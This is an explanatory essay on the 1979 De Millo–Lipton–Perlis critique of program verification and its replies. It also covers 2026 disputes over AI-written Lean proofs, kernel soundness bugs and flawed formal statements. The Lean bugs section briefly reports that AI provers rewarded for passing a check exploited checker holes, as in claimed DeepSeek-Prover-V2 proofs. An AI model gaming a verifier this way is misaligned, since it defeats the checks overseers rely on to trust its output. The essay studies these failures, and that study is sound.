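# De Millo, Lipton and Perlis on social processes and proofs, and the debate over provably safe AI

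## The 1979 paper and the dispute it started

Program verification means proving by formal logic that a computer program meets a stated specification. In the 1970s some prominent computer scientists hoped that it would replace testing as the way to make software reliable. De Millo, Lipton and Perlis (1979), in *Social Processes and Proofs of Theorems and Programs*, argued that this hope was unfounded. They wrote that mathematicians come to believe a theorem because other mathematicians read, criticise, rework and use its proof, and that nobody will ever do this with a proof about a working business program.

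Richard De Millo, Richard Lipton and Alan Perlis published their ten-page article in the May 1979 issue of *Communications of the ACM*, the magazine of the Association for Computing Machinery, and computer scientists still argue about it. Perlis, of Yale, had won the first Turing Award, the highest prize in computing. Lipton, also of Yale, and De Millo, of Georgia Tech, did not yet have tenure. The dispute now also covers a 2023 proposal by Max Tegmark and Steve Omohundro to let powerful AI systems act only where a machine-checked proof shows that they meet a safety specification.

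### What it means to prove a program correct

The idea of proving programs correct is nearly as old as the electronic computer. According to McCarthy's *The Very Idea of Program Verification* (1989), Alan Turing and John von Neumann each proved a small program correct, using a method that Robert Floyd generalized in 1967. Floyd attached logical statements, called assertions, to chosen points in a program, including its start and end. The prover then shows, for every path from one of these points to the next, that if the first assertion is true, the next one will be too. A loop needs an assertion that holds on every pass.

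In 1969 Tony Hoare turned this into a set of axioms and rules for reasoning about the program text itself. The basic unit has three parts, a precondition, a piece of program and a postcondition:

{x ≥ 0}  x := x + 1  {x ≥ 1}

This means that if x is at least 0 before the line runs, x is at least 1 afterwards. Hoare's rule for such a line makes the proof mechanical. The rule replaces x with x + 1 in the postcondition, x ≥ 1. The result, x + 1 ≥ 1, must hold beforehand, and it simplifies to the precondition, x ≥ 0. With the weaker precondition x ≥ −5, the proof would correctly fail, since a starting value of −5 gives −4. Other rules combine single lines into sequences, branches and loops, so the proof for a real program is a very long chain of small substitutions like this one. Hoare hoped for a confidence in programs "limited only by the reliability of the electronics", a phrase that Vardi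 (2022), in *Program Verification*, takes as the statement of the whole vision.

The precondition and postcondition together form a small specification, which is a precise statement in a formal language of what a system must or must not do. The chain of substitutions is a formal proof, a derivation in which every step follows from stated axioms by fixed rules, so a machine can check it. Today people write formal proofs in a proof assistant, software such as Lean, Isabelle or Rocq (formerly Coq). Because a proof assistant is a large program and has bugs, its designers confine the checking to a small kernel. The rest of the software may search for steps, try guesses and fill in details, but a proof counts only once the kernel has accepted each step, so trust in every proof depends on the kernel.

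The proofs that mathematicians publish are different. They are written mostly in ordinary language, for readers who know the field, and leave out whatever those readers can supply for themselves. *Mathematical Proof Between Generations* (2022) describes the common understanding that an author could keep expanding each step until she reached the axioms. This is possible in principle, but hardly anyone does it. De Millo and colleagues emphasized the difference. They pointed out that Bertrand Russell had shown that ordinary proofs can be reduced to symbols, but had needed three enormous volumes to reach the elementary facts of arithmetic.

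### How a theorem comes to be believed

De Millo, Lipton and Perlis describe a proof as a message. A mathematician who has just found one runs into the hall to look for a listener, takes over a colleague's blackboard, or sketches the idea on a napkin. She thinks again if her friends are unmoved, but if they find it plausible, she writes it up, circulates a draft and submits it to a journal, where referees must find it convincing. After publication, more people read it, and reviewing journals later examine it more slowly.

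Readers who believe the proof then put it in their own terms, which produces new versions of it. Gauss alone gave at least half a dozen proofs of his law of quadratic reciprocity, and by 1979 there were more than fifty. Mathematicians trust a theorem more if a generalisation of it holds up, or if they build on it and find no contradiction. Sometimes they use a technique from the proof in another area of mathematics. When Paul Cohen used a method called forcing in set theory in the 1960s, hardly anyone understood the proof. Other logicians reinterpreted and generalised it, and graduate students now learn it as routine. The community regards a theorem as established only after enough of this work.

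De Millo and colleagues cite Stanislaw Ulam's estimate that mathematicians publish 200,000 theorems a year, nearly all of which the profession ignores. The theorems that get attention are simple to state and pleasant to think about.

De Millo, Lipton and Perlis also describe how the social process handles errors. In 1879 Alfred Kempe published a proof that four colours are enough for any map, and it stood for eleven years before Percy Heawood found a fatal flaw. In the 1970s, two groups of topologists, one American and one Japanese, announced contradictory results about the same homotopy group (an algebraic object that describes how spheres can be mapped into a space). Both proofs involved heavy calculation. The groups exchanged proofs, and although each had every reason to find a mistake in the other's, neither could. A third group then produced another proof, which agreed with the American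 result, and the Japanese group went back to reconsider.

De Millo and colleagues conclude that a proof by itself does little to raise anyone's confidence, and that other mathematicians, rather than formal logic, correct a mathematician's errors. Their stories support this, but also show that the social process works less well than the article suggests. Kempe's readers took eleven years to find the error in his proof. In the homotopy affair, expert, motivated readers failed to find an error that had to be in one of two proofs, because both were long calculations, as verifications are.

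### Why verifications were "bound to fail"

A verification, the argument goes on, cannot travel this road. It is long: the proof for even a "puny" program runs to dozens of pages, and the authors imagine a 300-line program coming back from an automatic verifier with 20,000 lines of proof. It is also shallow, a mass of substitutions without an idea in it that anybody would want to borrow. Nobody will run into a friend's office with one. Since people do not read verifications, they cannot paraphrase, generalise or reuse them either, and so one believes a verification "as a pure act of faith, or not at all". Hence the sentence that made the article notorious: with no comparable social process among verifiers, program verification "is bound to fail". (The abstract is milder. There the authors say only that verification will not play the part in computing that proof plays in mathematics, and that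 it is hard to justify and manage.)

Critics have attacked both premises that the conclusion depends on: that confidence in a proof can come only through readers, and that verifications will never have readers.

De Millo and colleagues did not deny that programming resembles mathematics. They thought the verifiers had matched up the wrong things.

| In mathematics | The verifiers' counterpart | De Millo and colleagues' counterpart |
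|---|---|---|
| Theorem | Program | Specification |
| Proof | Verification | Program |
| Imaginary formal demonstration | None | Verification |

De Millo, Lipton and Perlis compare a specification to a theorem and a program to its proof. Programmers can read, discuss, improve and reuse a program, as mathematicians do with a proof. Verification corresponds to the complete formal derivation that mathematicians assume exists but never write down. This is the most constructive idea in the article, because it implies a remedy, which is to get more people to read and reuse the same well-made software.

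De Millo, Lipton and Perlis make several other arguments. The step from what people want to a formal specification must be informal. A proof that program and specification agree is worth little if programmers have adjusted each to fit the other. Real specifications are as long and peculiar as the programs they describe. A small change to a program can have unpredictable effects, so there is no reason to expect an old verification to hold for the new version. Formal derivations of even simple statements can be impossibly long, which rules out a fully automatic verifier. Designers who believe that a system cannot fail will remove its safeguards, so when it does fail, it will fail catastrophically, as the *Titanic* did. Engineers build bridges that stand, yet they aim for reliability and never for perfection.

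### Two versions and the first replies

De Millo, Lipton and Perlis had presented an earlier version of *Social Processes and Proofs of Theorems and Programs* in Los Angeles in January 1977, at a leading conference on programming languages. It differs from the 1979 text in tone and substance. They call verification "bound to fail" there too, but the phrase applies to verification "as perceived by a large segment of the computer science community". The ending is almost friendly. They see "every reason to believe" that social mechanisms can make verification more like real mathematics, and they suggest libraries of general, reusable structures and proofs at a higher level than the code. By 1979 they had dropped that hope and were predicting that verification could not be done, rather than criticizing how people were doing it. They had also added the rival analogy, the *Titanic* and the argument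 from small changes.

The most famous reply, *A political pamphlet from the Middle Ages*, was to the milder conference paper and came a year before the article in *Communications*. Edsger Dijkstra, who wrote it, was a Dutch computer scientist and one of the chief advocates of mathematical programming. The newsletter *Software Engineering Notes* printed the reply in April 1978, as Robert Glass recalls in his column *The Proof of Correctness Wars*. The two camps knew each other well. Perlis, Dijkstra, Hoare and John McCarthy had all sat on the committee for the programming language Algol, and Haigh, in *Assembling A Prehistory for Formal Methods*, traces much of the movement for mathematical programming to that circle.

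Much of Dijkstra's pamphlet is abuse, and it ends with a guess that a fondness for the programming language APL might explain the "venom" of De Millo, Lipton and Perlis. But it also contains real objections. Dijkstra calls the claim of failure plainly false, since everyone in the field knows of programs that a proof has made more trustworthy. He calculates that 20,000 lines of proof for 300 lines of program is 66 lines of proof per line, and asks who ever accepted that ratio as normal. It does not trouble him that some simple statements have impossibly long proofs, because a mathematician's job is to find the theorems with short ones. In his best objection, he asks how De Millo, Lipton and Perlis know that nobody communicates these proofs. He says they describe verifications as so long and ugly that they are unfit for communication "almost by definition", while people in the field were busy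 showing one another more elegant ways to do them. This contradicts the second premise, at least for small programs. The blog post *Dijkstra versus Perlis* (2008) quotes a later remark in which he still calls the work "a very obnoxious paper".

*Communications* printed eleven letters in November 1979 under the heading *Comments on Social Processes and Proofs*. Nine sided entirely or mostly with the paper. A manager in Philadelphia wrote that it was the first article in the magazine he had enjoyed since joining the association in 1973, and that it had explained to him why he need not wait for formal proofs of his programs. The friendly letters also had reservations. J. van den Bos of Nijmegen objected to the paper's description of theorems as "probably" true, asking what number one would attach to the probability and whether it would rise each time somebody used the theorem.

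W. D. Maurer, who taught verification at George Washington University, answered the article in seventeen numbered points. He responded to the claim that nobody runs out into the hall with a verification by telling a story about a colleague who could not work out why a certain short sorting program always stops. The program moves an index I up and down a list of 100 numbers and swaps neighbours that are out of order. To prove that such a loop ends, one looks for a whole number that never falls below zero and gets smaller on every pass. Maurer was a mile down the interstate when he thought of one, and he rushed back to the office to tell his colleague. His number was 2U − I + 99, where U is the number of pairs in the list, neighbours or not, that are out of order. It cannot be negative because I is at most 99 at the head of the loop. A pass without a swap raises I by 1, so the number falls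 by 1. A pass with a swap lowers U by 1 and moves I one place up or down, so the number falls by 3 or by 1.

De Millo and colleagues answered that Maurer had made their case for them. He could mull over his program because it was eleven lines long, clean and interesting, and nobody had ever doubted that people discuss algorithms. They asked whether he would have turned his car round for a report writer in a company's Cobol package for fixed assets. It is a good reply, and it narrows the claim by accepting that the social process does work on verifications of something short and interesting. The dispute then depends on how much software can be broken down into such pieces. They also said that no objective evidence showed verification to be as effective as ordinary testing, which was a fair claim in 1979.

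Leslie Lamport, then at SRI International in California, wrote the other hostile letter, which is mostly about the association's policy for publishing algorithms. The policy, printed in the same issue as the article, set rules for indentation and comments but did not require anyone to show that the algorithm worked. Lamport compared an unproved program to a conjecture, declined to have theorems "decided by a general election", and asked that programmers convince their readers as mathematicians do. In a later comment on this *Letter to the Editor* (1979), he complained that everybody had taken it for a rebuttal, when it was a plea to change the policy. His main criticism of De Millo and colleagues is in that comment. He said they had made some excellent observations but had then offered a false choice between sensible engineering that ignores verification altogether and a hopelessly unrealistic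 verification that only its most naive supporters wanted. He conceded that there were "quite a few" of those supporters. The criticism fits the 1979 text better than the 1977 one, which had left room for something in between.

McCarthy, the creator of the programming language Lisp, disputed the other premise. He wrote in 1989 that verifiers had known from the start that the proofs would be too long and dull for people to check, and had always meant machines to do it. He considered verification a branch of applied mathematics "and not a branch of sociology".

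### Whether the article damaged the field

Many people believe that the article did lasting harm. *Nice counterpoint to De Millo Lipton* (2009), a blog post, says the paper "supposedly killed the verification effort at the time". On 17 June 2021 De Millo and Lipton discussed the paper online with Harry Lewis of Harvard. Lipton (2021) had announced the event as a debate in *Thursday—June 17th—A Debate on Program Correctness*, but Bill Gasarch (2021) remarks in *I went to the "debate" about Program Verif and the Lipton-Demillo-Perlis paper* that it was no debate, since all three agreed. He lists among the points that came out of it that funding for verification fell and that the article discouraged students from entering the field. A verification researcher at Illinois angrily says the same under his post, adding that De Millo, Lipton and Perlis had written a "hit piece" about a young subfield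 and that many people lost their jobs because of it. Gasarch grants that the paper may have been a self-fulfilling prophecy.

Supporters and critics of the paper therefore agree on its effect, but neither side gives a grant total, names a cancelled programme or counts students. The evidence about verification's reputation is better. In his January 2010 editorial *More Debate, Please!*, Vardi wrote that the article had persuaded many computer scientists that verification was a futile area of research, and he later added that it had deeply affected him as a graduate student. The article also reached mathematicians when *The Mathematical Intelligencer* reprinted *Social processes and proofs of theorems and programs* in 1980.

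There are other reasons to doubt a collapse. Glass recalls that practising programmers largely ignored verification in 1977, so the article could have turned few of them against it. He also notes that the British government later required formal methods for some military software. Research continued too. Vardi points to Amir Pnueli's work on programs that run indefinitely and to model checking, an automated form of verification, both of which earned Turing Awards. When a listener brought up the field's prizes in 2021, De Millo replied that awards are a poor measure of success.

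In *Too Much Debate?*, a letter to *Communications* answering Vardi's editorial, De Millo and Lipton say that verification researchers met the article with "stony silence" and hardly cited it between 1979 and 1990. They suspect, but offer no evidence, that the field quietly used their arguments to set itself more modest goals. The lack of citations does not rule out an effect on funders and students, since citations would not record it.

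They refer readers to Donald MacKenzie's book *Mechanizing Proof* (2001) for the history, and Haigh also considers it the nearest thing to a satisfactory one. MacKenzie, a sociologist, finds that the main social force behind mechanised proof is the need to predict how computers will behave where lives and national security depend on them, and he traces the role of bodies such as the US National Security Agency. Such sponsors had reasons to pay for proofs regardless of what professors were reading. Brian Hayes, who reviewed the book in American Scientist (2002), attributes the rarity of large software proofs to tedium. Even a line such as x = y + 1 can change y if both names refer to the same place in memory, and the prover has to keep track of every such possibility. Present evidence suggests that the 1979 article hurt the standing of verification among computer scientists, but the claim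 that it also led to a loss of funding comes from stories told by people in the field.

### What the authors say now

In their 2010 letter, De Millo and Lipton stood by two predictions, that people would not write proofs of real systems and that specifying real systems would remain impossibly difficult. Lipton is less sure in *A Polemical Overreach?* (2019). The title comes from a colleague of Lewis who wanted the 1979 paper kept out of Lewis's anthology of classic works in computer science. Lewis included it, and his students name it as one of the two works they learn most from. Lipton says he has mixed feelings about the paper and thinks it made some good points that still hold, but he asks readers whether he, De Millo and Perlis had missed the point.

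He now says that a proof has to show why something is true, and he contrasts two results on packing spheres. Thomas Hales had to produce a formal proof of his theorem in three dimensions after hearing that his original argument was only 99% certain. Maryna Viazovska's proof in eight dimensions was so clear that other mathematicians understood it within days and helped her extend it to twenty-four dimensions within a week. This is a fair account of what mathematicians value, but it is a weaker objection than the one made in 1979, because someone buying software for a train's brakes wants it to be correct and doesn't need to understand why it is.

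The emphasis had changed again by 2022, when Lipton wrote in *Discussion About Proving—Again* that "Many hate our paper". He reduces the argument there to two parts, neither of which mentions readers. The first is that the meaning of correctness for a real system is terribly complex and full of special cases. The second is that the mathematicians' method of proof does not suit huge, complex statements. He and De Millo published a further paper on the subject in 2026.

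## Whether a proof can be trusted when nobody reads it

The usual answer to the argument about readers builds on McCarthy's. Nobody has to read a long formal proof, because the kernel of a proof assistant checks every step. People then need to trust only the kernel, which is short enough to read. Many people inspect it, and every submitted proof tests it again. De Millo, Lipton and Perlis said a verification would always lack these qualities.

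This settles whether a derivation is valid, but not whether the formal statement expresses the question people wanted answered, or whether anyone learns anything from the proof. Mathematicians had to deal with all three questions in 2026, when AI systems began to write formal proofs millions of lines long.

### Trusting a checker instead of a proof

According to *50 years of proof assistants* (2025), the idea of a kernel comes from Edinburgh LCF, a proof assistant that was announced in 1975 and had its manual published in 1979, the same year as De Millo, Lipton and Perlis's article. LCF users could search for a proof with any program they wrote, but only a fixed set of inference rules could produce a theorem. Proof assistants still work this way, so faulty automation does no harm, as *Formal verification of the S-two AIR* (2026) points out. The same holds when a language model writes the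 proof, however poor its guesses or reasoning, as long as the kernel works.

Andrea Asperti, Herman Geuvers and Raja Natarajan gave a more conciliatory version of the reply in 2009. They thought it hardly worth disputing that proofs and programs grow out of collaboration. But they denied that formal verification is opposed to collaboration, and wanted verification tools that make it easier. Mathlib, the main mathematical library for Lean, fits their description well. The people who write and maintain it criticise, generalise and reuse one another's definitions and theorems, while Lean's kernel checks the proof steps.

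Lawrence Paulson, who created the proof assistant Isabelle, argues in his blog post *Revisiting an early critique of formal verification* (2025) that the 1979 paper was wrong to claim that formal proofs would be impossibly long. The paper led readers to expect that a formal proof of one of Ramanujan's results would need 2,000 pages, but it took 20. One example cannot establish how long formal proofs are in general. Lance Fortnow, on the blog Computational Complexity (2026), suspects that the "de Bruijn factor", the length of the formal proof divided by the length of the human one, is very large in theoretical computer science.

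Paulson also gives evidence that expert readers can miss errors. Long after publishing one of his major papers, Fields Medalist Vladimir Voevodsky found that it rested on a false lemma, even though experts had been reading it all that time. Fukui (2026), in *The Referee Was Right, and So Was Lean*, explains that this happens because nobody checks a trusted author's hard technical arguments in detail.

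Klowden and Tao (2026), in *Mathematical Methods and Human Thought in the Age of AI*, describe how mathematicians judge proofs without such checking. An experienced reader forms an impression of a proof, which they call its "smell", well before going through the steps. This works because people with poor intuition usually make other visible mistakes too. AI-written mathematics can look flawless while containing an absurd error, such as the claim that all odd numbers are prime. The old social filter is therefore least reliable on AI-written proofs, which are now the most plentiful kind, so the case for a kernel is stronger than it was in 1979.

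### Proofs accepted before anyone had read them

In September 2026 Anthropic announced that its model Claude had written a complete formal proof of Fermat's Last Theorem. The work took eleven days, with little human help, and the proof has more than thirteen million lines. In 2024 Kevin Buzzard of Imperial College London had begun a five-year project with the same goal.

Fermat's Last Theorem is a rather easy test of the kernel reply. Mathematicians had already come to believe the theorem through the social process. Nick Katz's questions as a referee exposed a gap in the first version of Andrew Wiles's proof, and Wiles and Richard Taylor repaired it a year later. The theorem's statement is also easy to inspect because, as Guu (2026) points out in *Moonshine Conjecture Formalized*, it involves only positive integers, addition, equality and exponentiation.

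The Riemann Hypothesis, a famous conjecture about where a particular function equals zero, was a much harder test. On 20 November 2026 Levent Alpöge released a proof written with Claude, which consisted of a four-page note and 17,374,215 lines of Lean. He wrote that he had not yet mastered the mathematics around the argument. Fukui, a forensic psychiatrist who writes as an outsider to mathematics, describes the following day. Dozens of people rebuilt the proof on their own machines. Andrew Sutherland, who edits a number theory journal, compiled every file, listed the axioms used and ran a separately written kernel over the result. On 21 November the Mathlib Initiative and the organisation that develops Lean certified that the statement and the proof were correct. At that point nobody had written the argument out for human readers.

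This goes against the claim that one believes a verification "as a pure act of faith, or not at all". But people had already put a good deal of work into reading the statement. Alpöge proved the version of the hypothesis that was already in Mathlib. Buzzard and Jordan Ellenberg had noticed a danger in an early formulation. The zeta function has no value at 1, but Lean has to assign one, and if that value had been zero, the formal hypothesis would have been trivially false. David Loeffler and Michael Stoll showed that the value is about −0.98, and the current statement excludes the point. The kernel could not have done this work, which is the kind Asperti, Geuvers and Natarajan had in mind.

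### De Millo and Lipton's answer

Neither result has changed the minds of the two surviving authors, De Millo and Lipton. Their paper *The Industrialization of Noise* (2026) responds to OpenAI's release, on 6 October 2026, of 722 AI-written manuscripts claiming full or partial solutions to 372 open problems. Lean had checked 162 of them. De Millo and Lipton call the release "industrial pollution" of mathematics. They say that producing an argument now takes almost no effort, while the attention needed to judge one is as scarce as ever, so a company that publishes hundreds at once is using mathematicians as unpaid moderators. The kernel reply does not cover the 560 manuscripts without a Lean check, and the 1979 argument applies to them unchanged.

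They make three arguments against the other 162, about specification, who checks the checker, and usefulness. The first is that somebody must translate a problem into formal definitions before proving anything, and can get the translation wrong. Their example is Euler's formula, which says that a solid's corners minus its edges plus its faces equals 2. Euler assumed that solids have no holes. A picture frame gives 0 and a cube with a cavity inside gives 4, and mathematicians needed another century to find a definition that excluded such cases. If a model makes this kind of mistake, its proof will be valid but will prove a different statement.

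According to *AI Agent Swarms as Researchers* (2026), Lean accepted 34 of 71 tasks in one project because of a shortcut in a definition, with no real proof behind them. Guu, who helped to formalise a theorem connecting the largest sporadic finite simple group with number theory, gives a toy example in which a library defines "prime" to mean a prime greater than 3. The library can then prove that every prime leaves a remainder of 1 or 5 when divided by 6, which is false of 2 and 3, and later work may build on the mistake. Guu calls the build-up of unexamined definitions "semantic debt".

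De Millo and Lipton go too far, however, when they add that for truly interesting theorems the definitions will never be clean and provers "will always report *FAILED*". Fermat's Last Theorem and the Riemann Hypothesis are both interesting, and stating them takes little new vocabulary. The problem gets more serious as a statement needs more new vocabulary.

They argue that a formal proof only moves the need for trust elsewhere. They say a mathematician has to trust the model's reasoning, its translation into Lean, the compiler, the operating system and the kernel. They cite Ken Thompson's 1984 lecture, which showed that inspecting a program is not enough if the tools that compile it may be corrupt. Their list is too long, because the kernel checks the output of the model's reasoning, and the translation matters only where it affects the statement. The kernel, the compiler and the operating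 system do have to be trusted, and the kernel failed in the summer of 2026.

### The Lean bugs of 2026

Paulson wrote in 2016 that, as far as he knew, nobody had ever published a machine proof of a theorem that turned out to be false. Carneiro (2016), in *Talk on Formal Verification*, quotes the remark and adds that people usually demonstrate a bug in a prover by using it to prove a contradiction. Every statement follows from a contradiction, so a prover with such a bug can be used to prove anything.

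On 22 July 2026, Lean's developers (2026) fixed a kernel bug of this type that Patrick Hulin had found with the help of an OpenAI model. Only a hostile program running in the same process as the kernel could exploit the bug, and it did not affect comparator, the separate tool they recommend for checking untrusted proofs.

A worse failure followed within days. According to the Collatz conjecture, repeatedly halving even numbers, and tripling odd ones and adding 1, always leads to 1. On 25 July Ramana Kumar published a "disproof", made with AI assistance, which both Lean and nanoda, an independent checker, accepted. The proof was worthless because Lean's kernel had failed to check part of one unusual kind of definition, and this time Comparator gave no protection. According to the developers' account, *Postmortem for Lean kernel soundness bug #14576*, Kiran Gopinathan reduced the file to a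 short proof of a contradiction on 28 July, and they pushed a fix an hour after his report.

De Millo and Lipton say that nanoda failed because the two checkers had "shared architectural blind spots". Lean's developers disagree, saying that nanoda did not have the bug and that Kumar's file also exploited an unrelated bug in nanoda. Someone had reported that second bug independently, and a fix had only just come out. If checkers share their faults, adding more of them achieves little, but if the faults are separate, a bad proof has to exploit a different one in each checker. The developers' account is more specific, though it also shows that one determined author could defeat two checkers with one file.

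De Millo and Lipton call the episode the "summer of Lean soundness bugs", a phrase they take from Terence Tao's October text for mathematicians about Lean's reliability. Tao does not oppose formal proof; in March he and Klowden had suggested it as a possible way to check papers too long for referees.

More bugs emerged later. *Safety Is $\Pi_1$, Provability Is $\Sigma_1$* (2026) reports that version 4.34.0 of Lean fixed three soundness problems, which OpenAI had found by having AI systems attack the software. In *A “proof” of Fermat’s Last Theorem that fits the margin* (2026), the security firm Trail of Bits got Lean to display a few lines of nonsense as a checked proof of Fermat's Last Theorem. That bug was in text-handling code outside the kernel, and the developers have patched it too.

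The people in these cases were looking for holes, but an AI system can find one by accident. *Faults in Our Formal Benchmarking* (2026) describes an older bug, also outside the kernel, that let a search command report success when the kernel had not approved a theorem. At least three proofs claimed for the model DeepSeek-Prover-V2 depended on it. Developers train such models by rewarding whatever passes the check, so training may well turn up a hole that no honest mathematician would come across. This matters beyond mathematics because Tegmark and Omohundro would put a proof checker between an AI system and its actions.

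*Safety Is $\Pi_1$, Provability Is $\Sigma_1$* gives three ways to check a proof checker: run a second checker, prove the kernel correct in another theory, or keep the kernel small enough for people to read. Lean's users do all three. Lean's developers host kernels written by different people in C++, Rust and Lean itself, and check whether the kernels disagree. Two of the checkers that accepted the proof of the Riemann Hypothesis come with formal proofs that they cannot accept a false proof.

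None of this removes the need to trust the proof checker. By Gödel's second incompleteness theorem, if Lean's theory is consistent, it cannot prove its own consistency. De Millo and Lipton are right to object to the promise of "absolute correctness" on Lean's home page. They also warn of a "Single Point of Collapse", in which an undetected flaw in a shared library ruins everything built on it. But formal proofs are stored as files, so once someone finds a flaw, anyone can recheck old proofs with the repaired kernel. Kumar's false proof lasted three days, compared with eleven years for Kempe's.

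### What the statement means

*Verification abundance, adjudication scarcity* (Kallel and El Louadi, 2026) compares two results that OpenAI announced in the same year. On 20 May one of its models disproved Paul Erdős's 1946 conjecture about how many pairs among n points in the plane can be exactly one unit apart. The same day Noga Alon, Thomas Bloom, Timothy Gowers, Daniel Litt and Will Sawin posted a short version of the argument, which they called "digested" and "human-verified". They traced its main ideas to earlier mathematicians, and Sawin later worked out an explicit constant. The result entered the literature within weeks.

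On 1 August OpenAI published ten more results, each with a complete Lean proof. One was a counterexample to Alain Connes's rigidity conjecture. One can build an algebra of operators, called the group von Neumann algebra, from an infinite group, and Connes had conjectured that this algebra determines the group for certain very rigid groups. Each of OpenAI's groups combines an abelian group D with another group H that acts on it. Zhou (2026) explains in *ICC property (T) groups without W$^*$-superrigidity* that the algebra depends only on how H moves the points of a space derived from D, and that two different choices of D can give the same motion. In OpenAI's basic pair, every element of the first D gives zero when added to itself, but the second D has elements that give zero only when four copies are added together. The two groups therefore differ, although their algebras are the same.

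Within a day, a critique claimed that the groups lacked infinite conjugacy classes, a property the conjecture requires. A group has this property if every element except the identity has infinitely many conjugates. A mathematician at OpenAI rebutted the critique. Commentators found what looked like a mistake in the critique's group theory, and its author's institution seemed to exist only as a website. Some people asked language models which side was right. Four weeks later, Kallel and El Louadi wrote that the dispute was still open, and they took no side.

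They also measured the August release, in which the proofs came to 21,581,745 bytes and the statements to 56,901, a ratio of 379 to 1. A person who trusts the kernel has to read only the statements, and the one for Connes's conjecture is 223 lines long. But the twelve statement files contain 218 definitions of their own, where they could often have used Mathlib's. The Connes file has 22, including its own versions of the group von Neumann algebra and of infinite conjugacy classes. Another file defines its own Turing machines. To approve the Connes statement, a reader would have to know both von Neumann algebras and Lean, and very few people do. OpenAI's records list the release as "agent-reviewed".

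Kallel and El Louadi conclude that when proofs are easy to check, the work shifts to reading the statements being proved, which no machine can take over. They take their reason from the philosopher James Fetzer, who argued that a machine could compare a formal statement with an informal question only if someone had first made the question formal, and that we could then doubt whether this formal version matched the original question.

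Kallel and El Louadi's argument is sound, but the Connes affair illustrates it poorly. They report that the formal statement includes the condition on conjugacy classes and defines it in the standard way, and that the critics doubted whether OpenAI's lemmas established it for the groups in question. The critics were therefore doubting the derivation, which the kernel had already checked. If a theorem asserts that groups with certain properties exist, and its definitions are right, a gap in those lemmas would have made the proof fail that check. An expert did need to read the other definitions. Kallel and El Louadi also compare the May result with the August result that caused the most trouble, although the other nine came out in the same way.

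The conjecture is now known to be false. Zhou had drafted a separate counterexample by 27 July, before OpenAI's announcement, using a different construction. Zhou also relied heavily on AI, but checked the argument and takes responsibility for it. Zhou also describes OpenAI's groups as having infinite conjugacy classes, which the critique denied.

OpenAI, though, claimed an infinite family of different groups with the same algebra, while Zhou's theorem gives a pair. In *A Human Audit of OpenAI's AI-Generated Mathematical Proofs*, Sienicki and Sienicki (2026) reviewed 18 assessments of the ten August results and found no confirmed error in any main theorem. The only assessment of the Connes chapter is favourable, but they found no independent reproduction of the infinite family. The reference site MathWorld already lists the family as the answer to a further question, whether only finitely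 many such groups can share an algebra. On balance, the evidence favours OpenAI's claim, but people have checked it less thoroughly than they checked the May result.

The audit also records a reader's mistake. An early review reported an error in the chapter on quantum games, but the reviewer had worked from text extracted from a PDF. The extraction had dropped a bar over one symbol, which turned the probability of failure into the probability of success. The objection was correct only for the altered formula, and its authors withdrew it.

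### Whether anyone learns from the proof

De Millo and Lipton feel most strongly about usefulness. Even if the statement is right and the checker is perfect, they argue, a machine-checked proof that no one can read conveys only one bit of information, whether it was verified. They call such a proof "a monument built in a desert". Mathematicians value a proof for techniques they can use on other problems. If a graduate student can get nothing out of a manuscript, De Millo and Lipton say, it is useless.

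They propose that a company that believes its system has solved an important problem should test the result by choosing one theorem and sending somebody to explain it and take questions at a meeting of the American Mathematical Society, which accepts almost any reasonable abstract. This would be a good way to find out whether a result is intelligible and worth attention, but not to find errors in thirteen million lines.

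Some of OpenAI's proofs have already passed a version of this test. Within weeks, other mathematicians began to read, generalise and reuse them, as the 1979 paper described. Sienicki and Sienicki report that Francesco Fournier-Facio used a criterion from the August chapter on "non-sofic" groups to produce a different source of examples, and that Gábor Kun and Andreas Thom examined how the proof works and derived new groups from it. Song strengthened a result about lattices, which are regular grids of points. OpenAI had shown that it is hard to approximate the nearest grid point even within a factor of n^(1/400), where n measures the size of the problem, and Song raised this factor to nearly n^(1/8). *A Note on the OpenAI Construction of Counterexamples* (2026) works through manuscripts that OpenAI dated September and early October, and cites other new papers on the same family of conjectures.

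These mathematicians, however, worked from manuscripts in ordinary mathematical language, which people at OpenAI had prepared with the model's help. Their work shows that others can learn from proofs an AI system found, but not that anyone can learn from raw Lean code. The Riemann Hypothesis case is better evidence on that question. Within five days of the release, someone had rewritten the proof at about 1/150 of its original length. The first long guide for readers is 265 pages and still assumes thirteen hypotheses. Three mathematicians have proposed a public collaboration to produce a proof that people can read. Fukui calls the missing understanding an "understanding debt", which mathematicians have to make up because nobody can apply a method to the next problem without understanding why it works.

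## Large programs, changing programs and the limits of a specification

De Millo, Lipton and Perlis also raised objections that would stand even if everybody trusted the proof checker. They said that working programs are too large and change too often to verify, and that no formal specification fully captures what people want from a program. The evidence since 1979 goes against them on size, is mixed on change and largely supports them on specifications.

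### Size and automation

Supporters of verification in the 1970s expected to prove textbook algorithms correct first and then move on to large systems. They thought a large system consists of such algorithms, so its proof would be the sum of many small ones. De Millo and colleagues did not object to proofs of algorithms but denied that these could be combined into a proof of a large system, just as looking after a sleeping child for an hour does not scale up to raising a family of ten. They cited an estimate that more than half of the code in a production system consists of user interfaces and error messages, which they considered unverifiable by definition. Nobody had yet verified a working system, and they predicted that an automatic verifier given one would always return "NOT VERIFIED".

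Two projects have since produced such proofs. One verified seL4, a small operating-system core that controls what every other program on the machine may do. (Such a core is also called a kernel, but it is unrelated to the kernel of a proof assistant.) The seL4 team wrote an abstract specification of each operation, a more detailed version that can run, and the C code. They proved that every step the C code can take matches a step in the detailed version, which in turn matches one in the abstract specification. According to Trustworthy Systems, the research group behind seL4, the proof covers 7,500 of the 8,700 lines of C and takes up 200,000 lines of Isabelle, or about 3,500 printed pages. Design, programming and proof took about 25 person-years in total. The proof has about 27 lines for each verified line of code, less than half the ratio that Dijkstra had refused to accept as normal.

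The other project is CompCert, a compiler that translates most of the C language into machine instructions. Its central theorem, described in Leroy's *Formal verification of a realistic compiler*, is that the compiled program behaves exactly as the source program does, provided that CompCert produces output and the source program never performs an undefined operation, such as reading past the end of an array. The work took about three person-years and 42,000 lines of Coq. The compiler's algorithms make up 14% of those lines, and the correctness proof 76%.

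The two projects' proofs differ in how easily they divide into smaller ones. CompCert works in 14 passes, each with its own proof, and joining the proofs is trivial, because two passes that each preserve a program's behaviour also preserve it together. The seL4 proof is harder to divide because it relies on more than 150 invariants, conditions that every operation of the kernel must leave true. These took about 80% of the effort in the first stage of the proof. De Millo and colleagues were therefore right that the parts of a real system can depend on one another in ways that the parts of textbook algorithms do not, but wrong that this makes a proof impossible.

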